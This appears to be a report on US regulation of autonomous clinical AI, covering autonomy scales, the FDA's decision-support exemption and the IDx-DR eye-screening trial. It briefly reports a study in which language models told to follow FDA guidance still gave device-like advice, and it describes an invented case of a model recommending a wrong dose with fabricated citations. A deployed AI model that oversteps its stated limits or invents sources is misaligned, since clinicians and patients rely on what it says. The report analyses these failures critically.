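# Automated Clinical Decisions Without a Human in the Loop: Compliance and the Limits Regulators Can Set

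## What an automated clinical decision is and who regulates it

An automated clinical decision is a diagnosis, a prescription or another step in a patient's care that software completes without a clinician approving that particular case. Medical software has long advised doctors and nurses, who then made the decision. Some newer products make the decision themselves, and no single body in the United States determines whether that is allowed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, states decide who may practice medicine, insurers decide what they will pay for, and courts decide who is liable for an injury.

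When a patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years and the prescription is about to run out, software can take part in the renewal in four ways. It can show a clinician the patient's recent readings, kidney tests and last refill date. It can recommend renewal at the same dose. It can fill in the order for the clinician to check and sign. Or it can send the order to the pharmacy on its own.

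When the software only shows, recommends or drafts, a clinician must act before anything reaches the pharmacy. This arrangement has a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. When the software sends orders itself, a clinician may still watch the day's renewals on a screen and be able to stop any of them. That clinician is a *human on the loop*, who supervises and can intervene but does not approve each decision.

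A person *overrides* the software by rejecting or changing a decision it has made or proposed. A clinician in the loop does this by declining to sign, or by correcting the dose before signing, so the software's version never reaches the patient. A clinician on the loop has to notice a bad prescription renewal and cancel it, perhaps after the patient has collected the tablets.

An *autonomous function* is software that issues a diagnosis or takes a clinical action without a clinician approving that case first. Of the four versions of the renewal, only the one that sends the order is autonomous. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) relays a similar definition from the opening of a medical journal article, which describes agents that make care determinations "without per-case clinician review". A function can be autonomous whether a clinician on the loop supervises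 it or nobody does.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses "human-on-the-loop supervision" for an agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review. If the clinician must approve each package before anything happens, this is actually human-in-the-loop supervision. For any product, it is worth checking what happens when the clinician does nothing.

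### A scale from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. The four versions of the renewal fit the lower levels, and the top level applies only to a larger task.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | What it could look like for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
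| A0 | Informational support | Software shows the readings and refill dates |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software recommends renewal at the same dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the order and a clinician signs it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software sends the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs the treatment over months, changing the dose as readings come in |

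Two of the boundaries carry most of the weight. Between A1 and A2 the software starts to prepare something executable, and Liu and Liu require a person's explicit, informed authorization of that case before the order goes out. Between A2 and A3 that requirement falls away. This second boundary, which they call the delegation boundary, is where an action becomes an autonomous function. (A diagnosis that software issues on its own fits the scale less neatly, because the levels turn on who may execute an action.)

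The word "informed" makes A2 harder to meet than it looks. A clinician who signs two hundred renewals with one click, without opening them, has authorized them only in name, so on a plain reading of the definition that workflow is closer to A3. The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order and placing one as different levels of agency. It similarly favors human oversight before a high-consequence or irreversible action over "a nominal final review" at the end.

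Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action together, in the workflow where a clinic uses them, and never to a whole product. One program may show records, recommend renewals and send orders, and two hospitals may use the same program with a signature step switched on at only one of them. The level can even change from patient to patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose systems that act alone on a subset of cases and support the clinician on the rest. Such a system might renew the tablet for a patient with steady readings and only advise the doctor about a patient whose kidneys are failing. It would be working at A3 for the first patient and A1 for the second, so no single level would fit the whole product.

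The level depends on who has authority to execute the action and on whether a person authorizes the case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead it reaches and whether its scope can change, but they use these only to describe a system, not to assign its level. The drawback is that a recommendation busy doctors accept almost every time stays at A1, although in practice the software makes the decision.

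They attach two documents to the scale. The first, an "automation scope of practice", lists what the software may do and under which conditions. Its name comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. The second, an "autonomy safety case", links that permission to evidence from where the software is used and to the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions are not met, the clinic withholds, downgrades or suspends the action.

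The scale is a proposal and has no legal force. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and invented scenarios to show how the classification works, and they state that this does not establish that any delegated action is safe. They call for independent tests of whether different reviewers would assign the same level. They also do not treat higher levels as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* proposes a rival scale from L0 to L5, and the FDA suggested its own activity scale in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The dental scale also puts the critical change at level 3, where advice turns into delegated execution, which is mild evidence that this is a natural place to draw the line.

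### Products, practitioners and payers

The FDA can regulate a software function only if it meets the definition of a "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease generally does, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including electronic patient records, tools that merely display certain data, and some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that gives information or recommendations to help someone make a clinical decision. Clinical decision support is excluded only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

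How the FDA treats a product therefore depends largely on its *intended use*, the purpose the manufacturer claims for it. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel. Its intended use is to cut tissue, and a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" narrows the claim. A seller can also make such a claim orally. Likewise, if one company sells a program for viewing refill dates and another sells the same program for renewing prescriptions, they have made different claims, and the FDA may treat the two products differently.

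States regulate the people who practice medicine, through medical boards that license them. State laws define the practice of medicine as covering assessment, diagnosis and treatment, including prescribing, according to Healthcare Innovation's *States Putting More Scrutiny on Patient-Facing AI Use Cases*. The states hold this power because the Tenth Amendment leaves them to protect the health and safety of their citizens, according to the boards' national federation, quoted on the legal blog Health Law Advisor. Congress respected this division of power when it wrote the federal device law. Under the U.S. Code section *Practice of medicine* (2024), that law does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient, for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The same section preserves the FDA's power to restrict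 how companies sell, distribute and label devices.

This arrangement assumed that a product and a practitioner are different things. A prescription renewal that software sends by itself is both a product function and, under the usual state definitions, an act reserved for a licensed person. Utah lets a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions by software in a pilot, and the state and the company hold that prescribing falls under licensing law. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, replies that the software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. An activity can fall under both sets of rules, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. The law firm Dinsmore points out in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that Utah can waive its own rules on licensure and telehealth prescribing for the pilot, but the FDA's rules still apply.

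Whether the division should survive is disputed. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license AI instead of treating it only as a device. They discuss the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. Bressman later took the bill's existence as a sign that current law is at least unsettled. Some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FSMB has charged a workgroup with drafting recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

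Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and private insurers decide only which services they will pay for. Doctors bill them using a shared set of codes called CPT, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) classifies the work AI does as "assistive," "augmentative," or "autonomous." Work is augmentative when the machine produces clinically meaningful output that a physician or other qualified professional must still interpret, and autonomous when the machine draws the conclusions "without concurrent physician" involvement. According to the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the panel in charge of the codes accepted revisions in May 2026 that sharpen the distinctions among the three categories.

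These billing terms do not correspond exactly to A0 to A4, because the AMA looks at who interprets the data and Liu and Liu look at who authorizes the action. A program that reads a scan on its own and then drafts an order for a doctor to sign could count as autonomous for billing but as A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. A billing code for autonomous work also does not authorize anyone to do it, and the work does not become unlawful if an insurer refuses to pay for it.

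### Device classes and the routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control it needs to be reasonably sure they are safe and effective. It describes Class I as low to moderate risk, Class II as moderate to high and Class III as high. *General controls* apply to every device and include registering with the agency, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. Class II devices must also meet *special controls*, which are binding requirements the FDA sets for one type of device, such as particular tests, labeling or user training. Class III devices also need premarket approval.

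*Premarket authorization* is the FDA's permission to sell a device, and there are three main routes to it:

- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in intended use, technology and performance. This is the usual route for Class II.
- **De Novo classification.** The company has a new type of device with low or moderate risk and nothing suitable to compare it with. The FDA places the new type in Class I or II.
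- **Premarket approval (PMA).** The company submits evidence, including clinical evidence, that a Class III device is safe and effective.

The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that device types that reached the market only after Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 start in Class III automatically, "regardless of the risk they pose". De Novo exists so that the maker of a fairly harmless new program does not face the same demands as the maker of a new heart valve. The route matters especially for autonomous functions, because a company whose software does something no lawful device has done before has no existing device to claim equivalence to.

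Many simple devices need no authorization. The FDA estimates that about 74% of Class I devices are exempt from the 510(k) process. Most AI devices are not so simple. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 of them since 1995, most through 510(k). Bressman, Shachar and Stern observe that these tools mostly perform narrow, well-defined tasks, so the total does not measure how many act on their own.

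The requirements on a company also differ in legal force. Congress passes *statutes*, such as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which bind both the FDA and companies. The FDA issues *regulations* under those statutes, such as the rule that puts the clinical mercury thermometer in Class II. Regulations are also binding, although federal courts can review whether the agency has exceeded its powers. The FDA also issues *guidance* explaining how it currently interprets the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA", and a company may choose another approach.

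Companies follow guidance anyway, since it is the best available indication of what an FDA reviewer will accept. The FDA also uses guidance to announce *enforcement discretion*, its choice not to enforce a requirement that legally applies. If the FDA calls for a clinician to confirm each result, how binding that is depends on where it appears. A company must comply with a special control, but it can use a different safeguard from the one recommended in guidance, provided the product still meets the statute. A discussion paper carries even less weight because it only invites comment.

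### Three meanings of "compliant"

A company that calls its autonomous software "compliant" may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a dedicated AI statute in the United States, where regulators rely on existing device, privacy and consumer-protection law.

*Authorized as a product* means that the FDA has cleared, classified or approved the device for the use the company claims, or that the law requires no such step. The FDA's silence does not count as authorization. Cooley finds that state attorneys general have led enforcement against chatbot operators so far, and attributes this more to timing and resources at the FDA than to any real limit on federal authority.

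*Lawful as medical practice* means that state law allows the act and that a licensed person is responsible for it where the law requires one. Even if the renewal software wins De Novo classification, a state could still regard each unsigned order as prescribing without a license. Conversely, a waiver like Utah's deals with the state's own licensing rules for one pilot but leaves the software's device status open.

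*Acceptable under privacy and liability law* concerns how the company handles patient records and who pays when the software causes harm. FDA and state permission would not excuse a company for selling its patients' medication lists, and would not by itself settle a claim from a patient injured by a wrong renewal.

Litigation over general-purpose chatbots already divides along these lines. The law firm Steptoe describes Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI, which alleges the unauthorized practice of medicine by bots that posed as licensed psychiatrists. That suit concerns whether anyone had the right to offer the service. Steptoe also describes about a dozen product-liability cases, now joined in one proceeding in San Francisco, over who must pay for suicides and other mental-health harms in which ChatGPT allegedly played a role. In October 2026, the AMA published a framework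 for how the parties should share responsibility when clinical AI fails, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* The framework is a professional association's view and does not bind courts.

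## Where advice to a clinician ends and a regulated decision begins

Whether a company needs the FDA's permission to sell clinical software often depends on one paragraph of federal law, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added this paragraph, which excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. If the software meets all four of the paragraph's conditions, the company does not have to make a device submission or meet special controls. Two of the conditions presuppose a health professional who reads the software's advice and then decides, so an autonomous function cannot meet them.

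The provision in the U.S. Code applies to each software function separately, based on what the maker intends that function to do. Suppose a program shows a doctor treatment options and also sends prescriptions by itself. The FDA cannot regulate the display of options just because the prescribing function is a device, but it can assess how the display affects the prescribing.

### The four criteria

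In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets the paragraph and numbers the conditions as criteria 1 to 4. Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data the software takes in, criterion 3 concerns what it produces and for whom, and criterion 4 concerns whether the reader can check that output.

Under criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG). A program that analyzes a scan is therefore a device, even if a radiologist carefully checks the result, but one that works from the radiologist's written report can meet the criterion.

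"Pattern" is the most difficult term here. The FDA takes it to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so one glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable and the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is not. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. It accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but it treats a series of troponin tests (a marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) finds that the agency's latest wording does little to clarify where the boundary lies. The article also notes that the FDA deleted a statement that sampling frequency matters. But two of the agency's examples, both about intervals between heartbeats, still give sampling frequency as the reason for the FDA's conclusion.

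Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information. That can be information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general information, such as clinical guidelines and published studies. The FDA used to limit patient information to what clinicians commonly discuss. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the agency now also accepts information whose relevance to the patient rests on "well-understood and accepted sources." The law firm Covington points out that this leaves unclear whether tools built on novel data or emerging evidence meet the criterion.

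To meet criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists count as professionals, but patients and their families do not. The FDA reads "recommendations" narrowly, as information and options that the professional can weigh along with everything else they know. This excludes "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". For example, a list of approved asthma drugs meets the criterion, but a sepsis alarm does not.

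Criterion 4 requires that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the software's maker state the intended use and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing data. Because this is guidance, the maker may satisfy the criterion another way.

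Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program is a device can depend on what it discloses to doctors. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient using outcomes from a database of clinical studies, and the FDA does not consider it a device. The FDA does consider a program that ranks depression treatments using the same kind of database a device, because its maker does not give doctors the full study reports, and the program does not identify which studies best match the patient or show the warnings from the labeling. The company could probably take the program out of the FDA's jurisdiction by showing doctors more, without changing the ranking.

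Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can still regulate a software function that meets all four criteria as a device if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must first publish its evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days. Congress also preserved the agency's power over software that meets the statutory test for Class III.

### The January 2026 guidance

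The FDA replaced its stricter 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, without a formal comment period, and issued a slightly corrected version of the new guidance on January 29. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Covington concluded that the change was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and the details mostly support that conclusion.

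The largest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA insisted on a list of options, so developers seemed to need alternatives even where only one treatment made sense. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

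Cooley says software that gives a single recommendation can be "non-device", which goes further than the guidance does. Covington and The National Law Review both read the guidance to mean that the FDA still considers a single recommendation a device function but has chosen not to enforce the rules. The difference matters to a company planning years ahead, because the FDA can end its enforcement discretion by changing its policy, but it needs a formal order to bring a product that Congress has excluded back under regulation.

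Both firms also note that the FDA has not explained how to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The closest it comes is an example in which software suggests a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable."

The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, as Covington observes, but its reason has changed. In 2022 the agency held that such software failed criterion 3, and critics replied that Congress had written no such limit. The FDA now bases the rule on criterion 4, reasoning that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It still has not defined "time-critical".

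The FDA's examples show roughly where the boundary lies. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if the back pain follows an injury. The FDA also accepts software that estimates a patient's risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements. The exclusions extend beyond emergencies to software that uses readings such as daily heart rate to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital.

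Under criterion 4, the FDA also considers how automated the software is, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It says a clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that urgency makes both errors worse.

The FDA's position on software for patients has not changed. The agency says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some of this software. Covington notes that the FDA's early drafts proposed enforcement discretion for certain consumer tools. The agency dropped the idea in 2022 and did not revive it in 2026. It also did not address AI directly, so its view of AI-generated prescription renewals remains unclear. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize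 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI.

### One risk score in five versions

One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A doctor sees the result and decides what to do.

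On criterion 1, the BNP level is a finished laboratory result and the blood pressure is an ordinary reading, so the software analyzes no signal or pattern. A month of continuous readings from a wearable monitor would change that. All four inputs are ordinary medical information, which satisfies criterion 2. Criterion 3 is harder to meet because the score, though it goes to a professional who is free to disregard it, is a single output and not a list of options, so the FDA places it among the products covered by enforcement discretion. To meet criterion 4, the maker must still explain how it built the score, describe the patients used to test it, and flag gaps such as a missing smoking history.

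Small changes to this program produce different regulatory results. The first three versions in the table come from the FDA, and the last two apply the FDA's rules to the same score.

| Version | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a doctor the risk of future events | Single output (criterion 3) | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | The inputs (criteria 1 and 2) | Device under FDA oversight |
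| Shows a doctor the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Too little time for review (criterion 4) | Device under FDA oversight |
| Shows the patient the risk and recommends treatment | No professional receives the advice (criterion 3) | Device, unless another policy relaxes enforcement |
| Prescribes a statin by itself above a set risk | No professional decides (criteria 3 and 4) | No exemption as decision support |

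The 24-hour version may lose its protection even if it uses exactly the same inputs, because a doctor who learns that a patient could have a heart attack by tomorrow may have to act before reading how the maker validated the score. The patient's version fails even if it comes with an excellent explanation, because the law requires a professional to receive it.

The version that prescribes gives no one a recommendation. Having a clinician on the loop probably would not make it exempt, because the statute exempts software that supports a professional's decision, and this software's prescriptions take effect whether or not the professional makes a decision.

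Software loses this exemption when the clinician is removed, and the ordinary definition of a device then applies. That does not make the software illegal, but its maker usually needs one of the routes to market, and the FDA has the same powers over it as over any other device. Keeping a clinician in the loop does not guarantee the exemption. The FDA regulates the 24-hour score even though a doctor reads it and decides what to do.

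The rule also gives companies a reason to keep a clinician's signature in the workflow even if the signature adds little. Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends and enables. Doctors who sign without reading defeat the exemption's purpose, but the maker does not clearly lose its protection for that reason alone.

### Whether a clinician's review can replace the FDA's

The exemption rests on the idea that a doctor who can see why software recommends a drug can also reject a bad recommendation. If so, the FDA does not need to examine the software before it goes on sale.

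Parts of the industry think the FDA has trusted doctors too little. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw its 2022 guidance. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the coalition argued that the FDA was exceeding its authority by trying to regulate clinical practice and was breaching limits set in the Cures Act. MedTech Dive reports that the group wanted software to be allowed to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency alone to make software a device. In practice, the FDA has since largely granted the request on single recommendations, but not the one on urgency. BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reports that Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed another petition on First Amendment grounds. Some companies welcomed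 the 2022 guidance for its clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes software that detects sepsis.

Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, wrote *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) before the agency revised its policy. He warned that software could be regulated as a device merely because its analysis was so good that doctors would tend to accept it. Makers of electronic record systems had already left out useful features to avoid regulation. Gottlieb proposed that the FDA judge software by how it presents its analysis rather than by how clinicians might use it. Tools that met FDA criteria for design and validation could be sold without premarket review, and the agency would check their performance in use. His proposal still excludes tools that make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions.

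Gottlieb also cites a study that is hard to reconcile with the theory. ChatGPT-4 showed better clinical reasoning than the participating physicians, yet giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb attributes this partly to the separate portal they had to use. But doctors who do not recognize when software is right may also miss its mistakes.

The FDA limits the exemption mainly because of automation bias. The law firm Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their working lives. One conference paper is thin support for such a broad rule, but a weak citation doesn't show that the concern is wrong. Experiments on how clinicians respond to software are a better test.

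The FDA can also argue, without relying on psychology, that a doctor with no time to read the basis for a recommendation cannot review it. But before the FDA issues a formal order to regulate exempt software again, the statute requires it to consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. One could therefore argue against the agency that Congress meant it to deal with urgency case by case through that procedure, not through a general rule in guidance.

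Other critics think the exemption requires too much of clinicians. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that generative language models fail criterion 4 for three reasons. First, a model produces its answer through a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can usefully inspect, and it generates any explanation the same way. Second, its citations may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. Third, it typically presents one confident answer that hides its uncertainty.

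Xu illustrates the danger with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL (a sign of reduced kidney function) and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The model recommends 5 mg twice a day and cites guideline text that does not exist. The prescribing information calls for 2.5 mg if a patient meets at least two of three conditions, and this patient meets all three: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5. A busy physician approves the higher dose, and the patient has a severe hemorrhage.

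The case supports only part of the argument. The physician could not see how the model arrived at the dose but could have checked it against the drug's label. A clinician's review can work without access to the model's reasoning when the clinician has an outside standard to check the answer against and time to do so. Review is much weaker when a model uses hundreds of variables to produce a risk estimate that no guideline contains.

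Xu also asks for more than the FDA does. The agency recommends a summary of the "general approach" and information about the data and validation. According to The National Law Review, the 2026 wording gives developers more ways to comply. This makes the exemption easier to obtain, but it also makes the theory harder to defend, because a maker might formally satisfy criterion 4 while the doctor still cannot tell the reason for a particular patient's dose.

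It can also be hard to keep a general-purpose model within the exemption. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's guidance, but both readily produced device-like advice across a range of scenarios. Those models are now well out of date, but the problem remains, because the law classifies software by its intended function and a chatbot can answer almost any question. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a related problem in European law, which uses a system's intended purpose to determine whether it informs a decision or drives it, although its real influence depends on how people behave.

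In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative tools to reach clinics without the FDA sign-off they would probably have needed under the old policy. They argue that explainable and traceable output is not enough for a safe hand-off to a doctor. Researchers still need to find out how much to show and when, including whether a long list of possible diagnoses helps or leads to unnecessary tests. The FDA advises makers to avoid information overload but has no tested format to recommend.

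*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups, which represent clinicians, have told the FDA that the makers of these devices are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, and they were talking about regulated devices. Still, if doctors are poorly placed to evaluate a tool that the FDA has reviewed, they are hardly better placed to evaluate an unreviewed one.

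However, premarket review is not very demanding. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review by the company founder Michael Craige, reports that randomized trials support under 2 percent of authorized AI devices. It also cites an analysis finding that most public summaries of 510(k) submissions lack details such as study design and sample size. The lack of premarket review may therefore be a smaller loss than it seems for a hospital that buys an exempt tool.

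A 2023 federal rule requires developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about how they built, tested and maintain each AI tool they supply, including tools that are not medical devices. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the requirement, saying the disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful. Craige replies that they were mainly for hospital purchasing and quality committees, not for doctors at the bedside. The proposal was not final in August 2026. If it takes effect, those committees will have to negotiate with each vendor for any of this information that the vendor does not already disclose to meet criterion 4.

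## Devices that already act without a clinician's approval

Several companies sell software that makes diagnoses or sets doses without a clinician approving each case, and each product is authorized for one narrow task. The first autonomous system to make a diagnosis was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorized it in April 2018 through the De Novo route. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

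### Eye screening with IDx-DR

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. The IDx-DR software lets a primary care office screen patients during an ordinary visit. Staff can learn to use the camera, but a family doctor may not feel able to interpret the photographs. The software therefore reads them in place of a specialist, and the doctor who receives the result has little practical way to check it.

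The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The photographs go to a server, where one algorithm checks their quality. A second then looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result for the patient.

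If the images are good enough, the software gives one of two results, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). Either it has found signs of more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should come back for another screening in a year. Professional guidelines recommend that patients with more than mild disease be evaluated for possible treatment, not just examined again the next year. The software does not grade the disease further, propose a treatment or look for anything else.

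The software gives no diagnosis from blurred or badly framed photographs. In the trial, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eyedrops and try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. If the last attempt fails, the software reports insufficient quality. Under the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in the consultancy Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, doctors should then retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. That is sensible, because 10 of the 33 trial patients without a readable result had more than mild disease.

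#### The trial and its thresholds

IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial and designed it with input from the FDA. Ten primary care offices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the data were final, so the company could not adjust the system during the trial.

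Each patient also had a much more thorough examination, in which certified photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina and scanned its thickness. Three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. The researchers could compare the two examinations for 819 patients.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. IDx-DR reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% agreed in advance.

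The system exceeded both thresholds, but the result for sensitivity is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. For sensitivity, the researchers formally tested only whether they could rule out a value of 75%, which they could. The whole interval for specificity lies above the threshold.

An almost identical version of the device had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to its stricter comparison and partly to photographs taken by beginners. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the device to miss about 3 of every 100 cases, but it missed about 13 of every 100 in the trial.

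Most of the missed cases were less dangerous ones. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted patients whose swelling was visible only on the thickness scan.

The paper also cites older studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those specialists saw different patients under different conditions, so the figures do not prove that the software is better. They do show that doctors, the realistic alternative to the software, also miss cases.

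#### What the accuracy means for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have readable images and 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would look like this:

| Result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

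About half of the referred patients (87 of 171) would have the disease. Of those told to come back in a year, 98.5% would be free of it, but 13 people would have it. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct because about 24% of the patients had the disease. The company had deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes. A clinic with healthier patients will get more false alarms from the same software.

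The FDA accepted these errors because their consequences are usually limited. A false alarm leads to an eye exam that the patient should have every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch it. This reasoning depends on patients returning for screening, but the system was built because attendance was poor.

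The software also does not screen for other eye diseases. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its labeling includes a warning about this. But a patient who is told that their eye test was negative may easily conclude that their eyes are fine.

#### The special controls

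With the De Novo decision the FDA created a new type of Class II device, the "retinal diagnostic software device". Its special controls, in 21 CFR 886.1100, bind IDx-DR and every later product of the same type. The text, available in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires the maker to:

- document the software, its algorithms, its cybersecurity and its possible failures;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals;
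- measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
- provide a training program and test whether it works;
- define in advance which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- label the product with its performance and warn that patients need follow-up care.

To address the requirement on variation, IDx photographed 24 people ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. Every readable set of images gave the same result for 23 of them. The remaining person received one result that differed from the other nine.

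The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. The figures of 85% and 82.5% apply only to this trial, and a later company would have to agree on its own figures with the FDA. The regulation also does not require a clinician to confirm the result. The makers must train the person who takes the photographs, because no one else would catch a bad one.

#### Later systems

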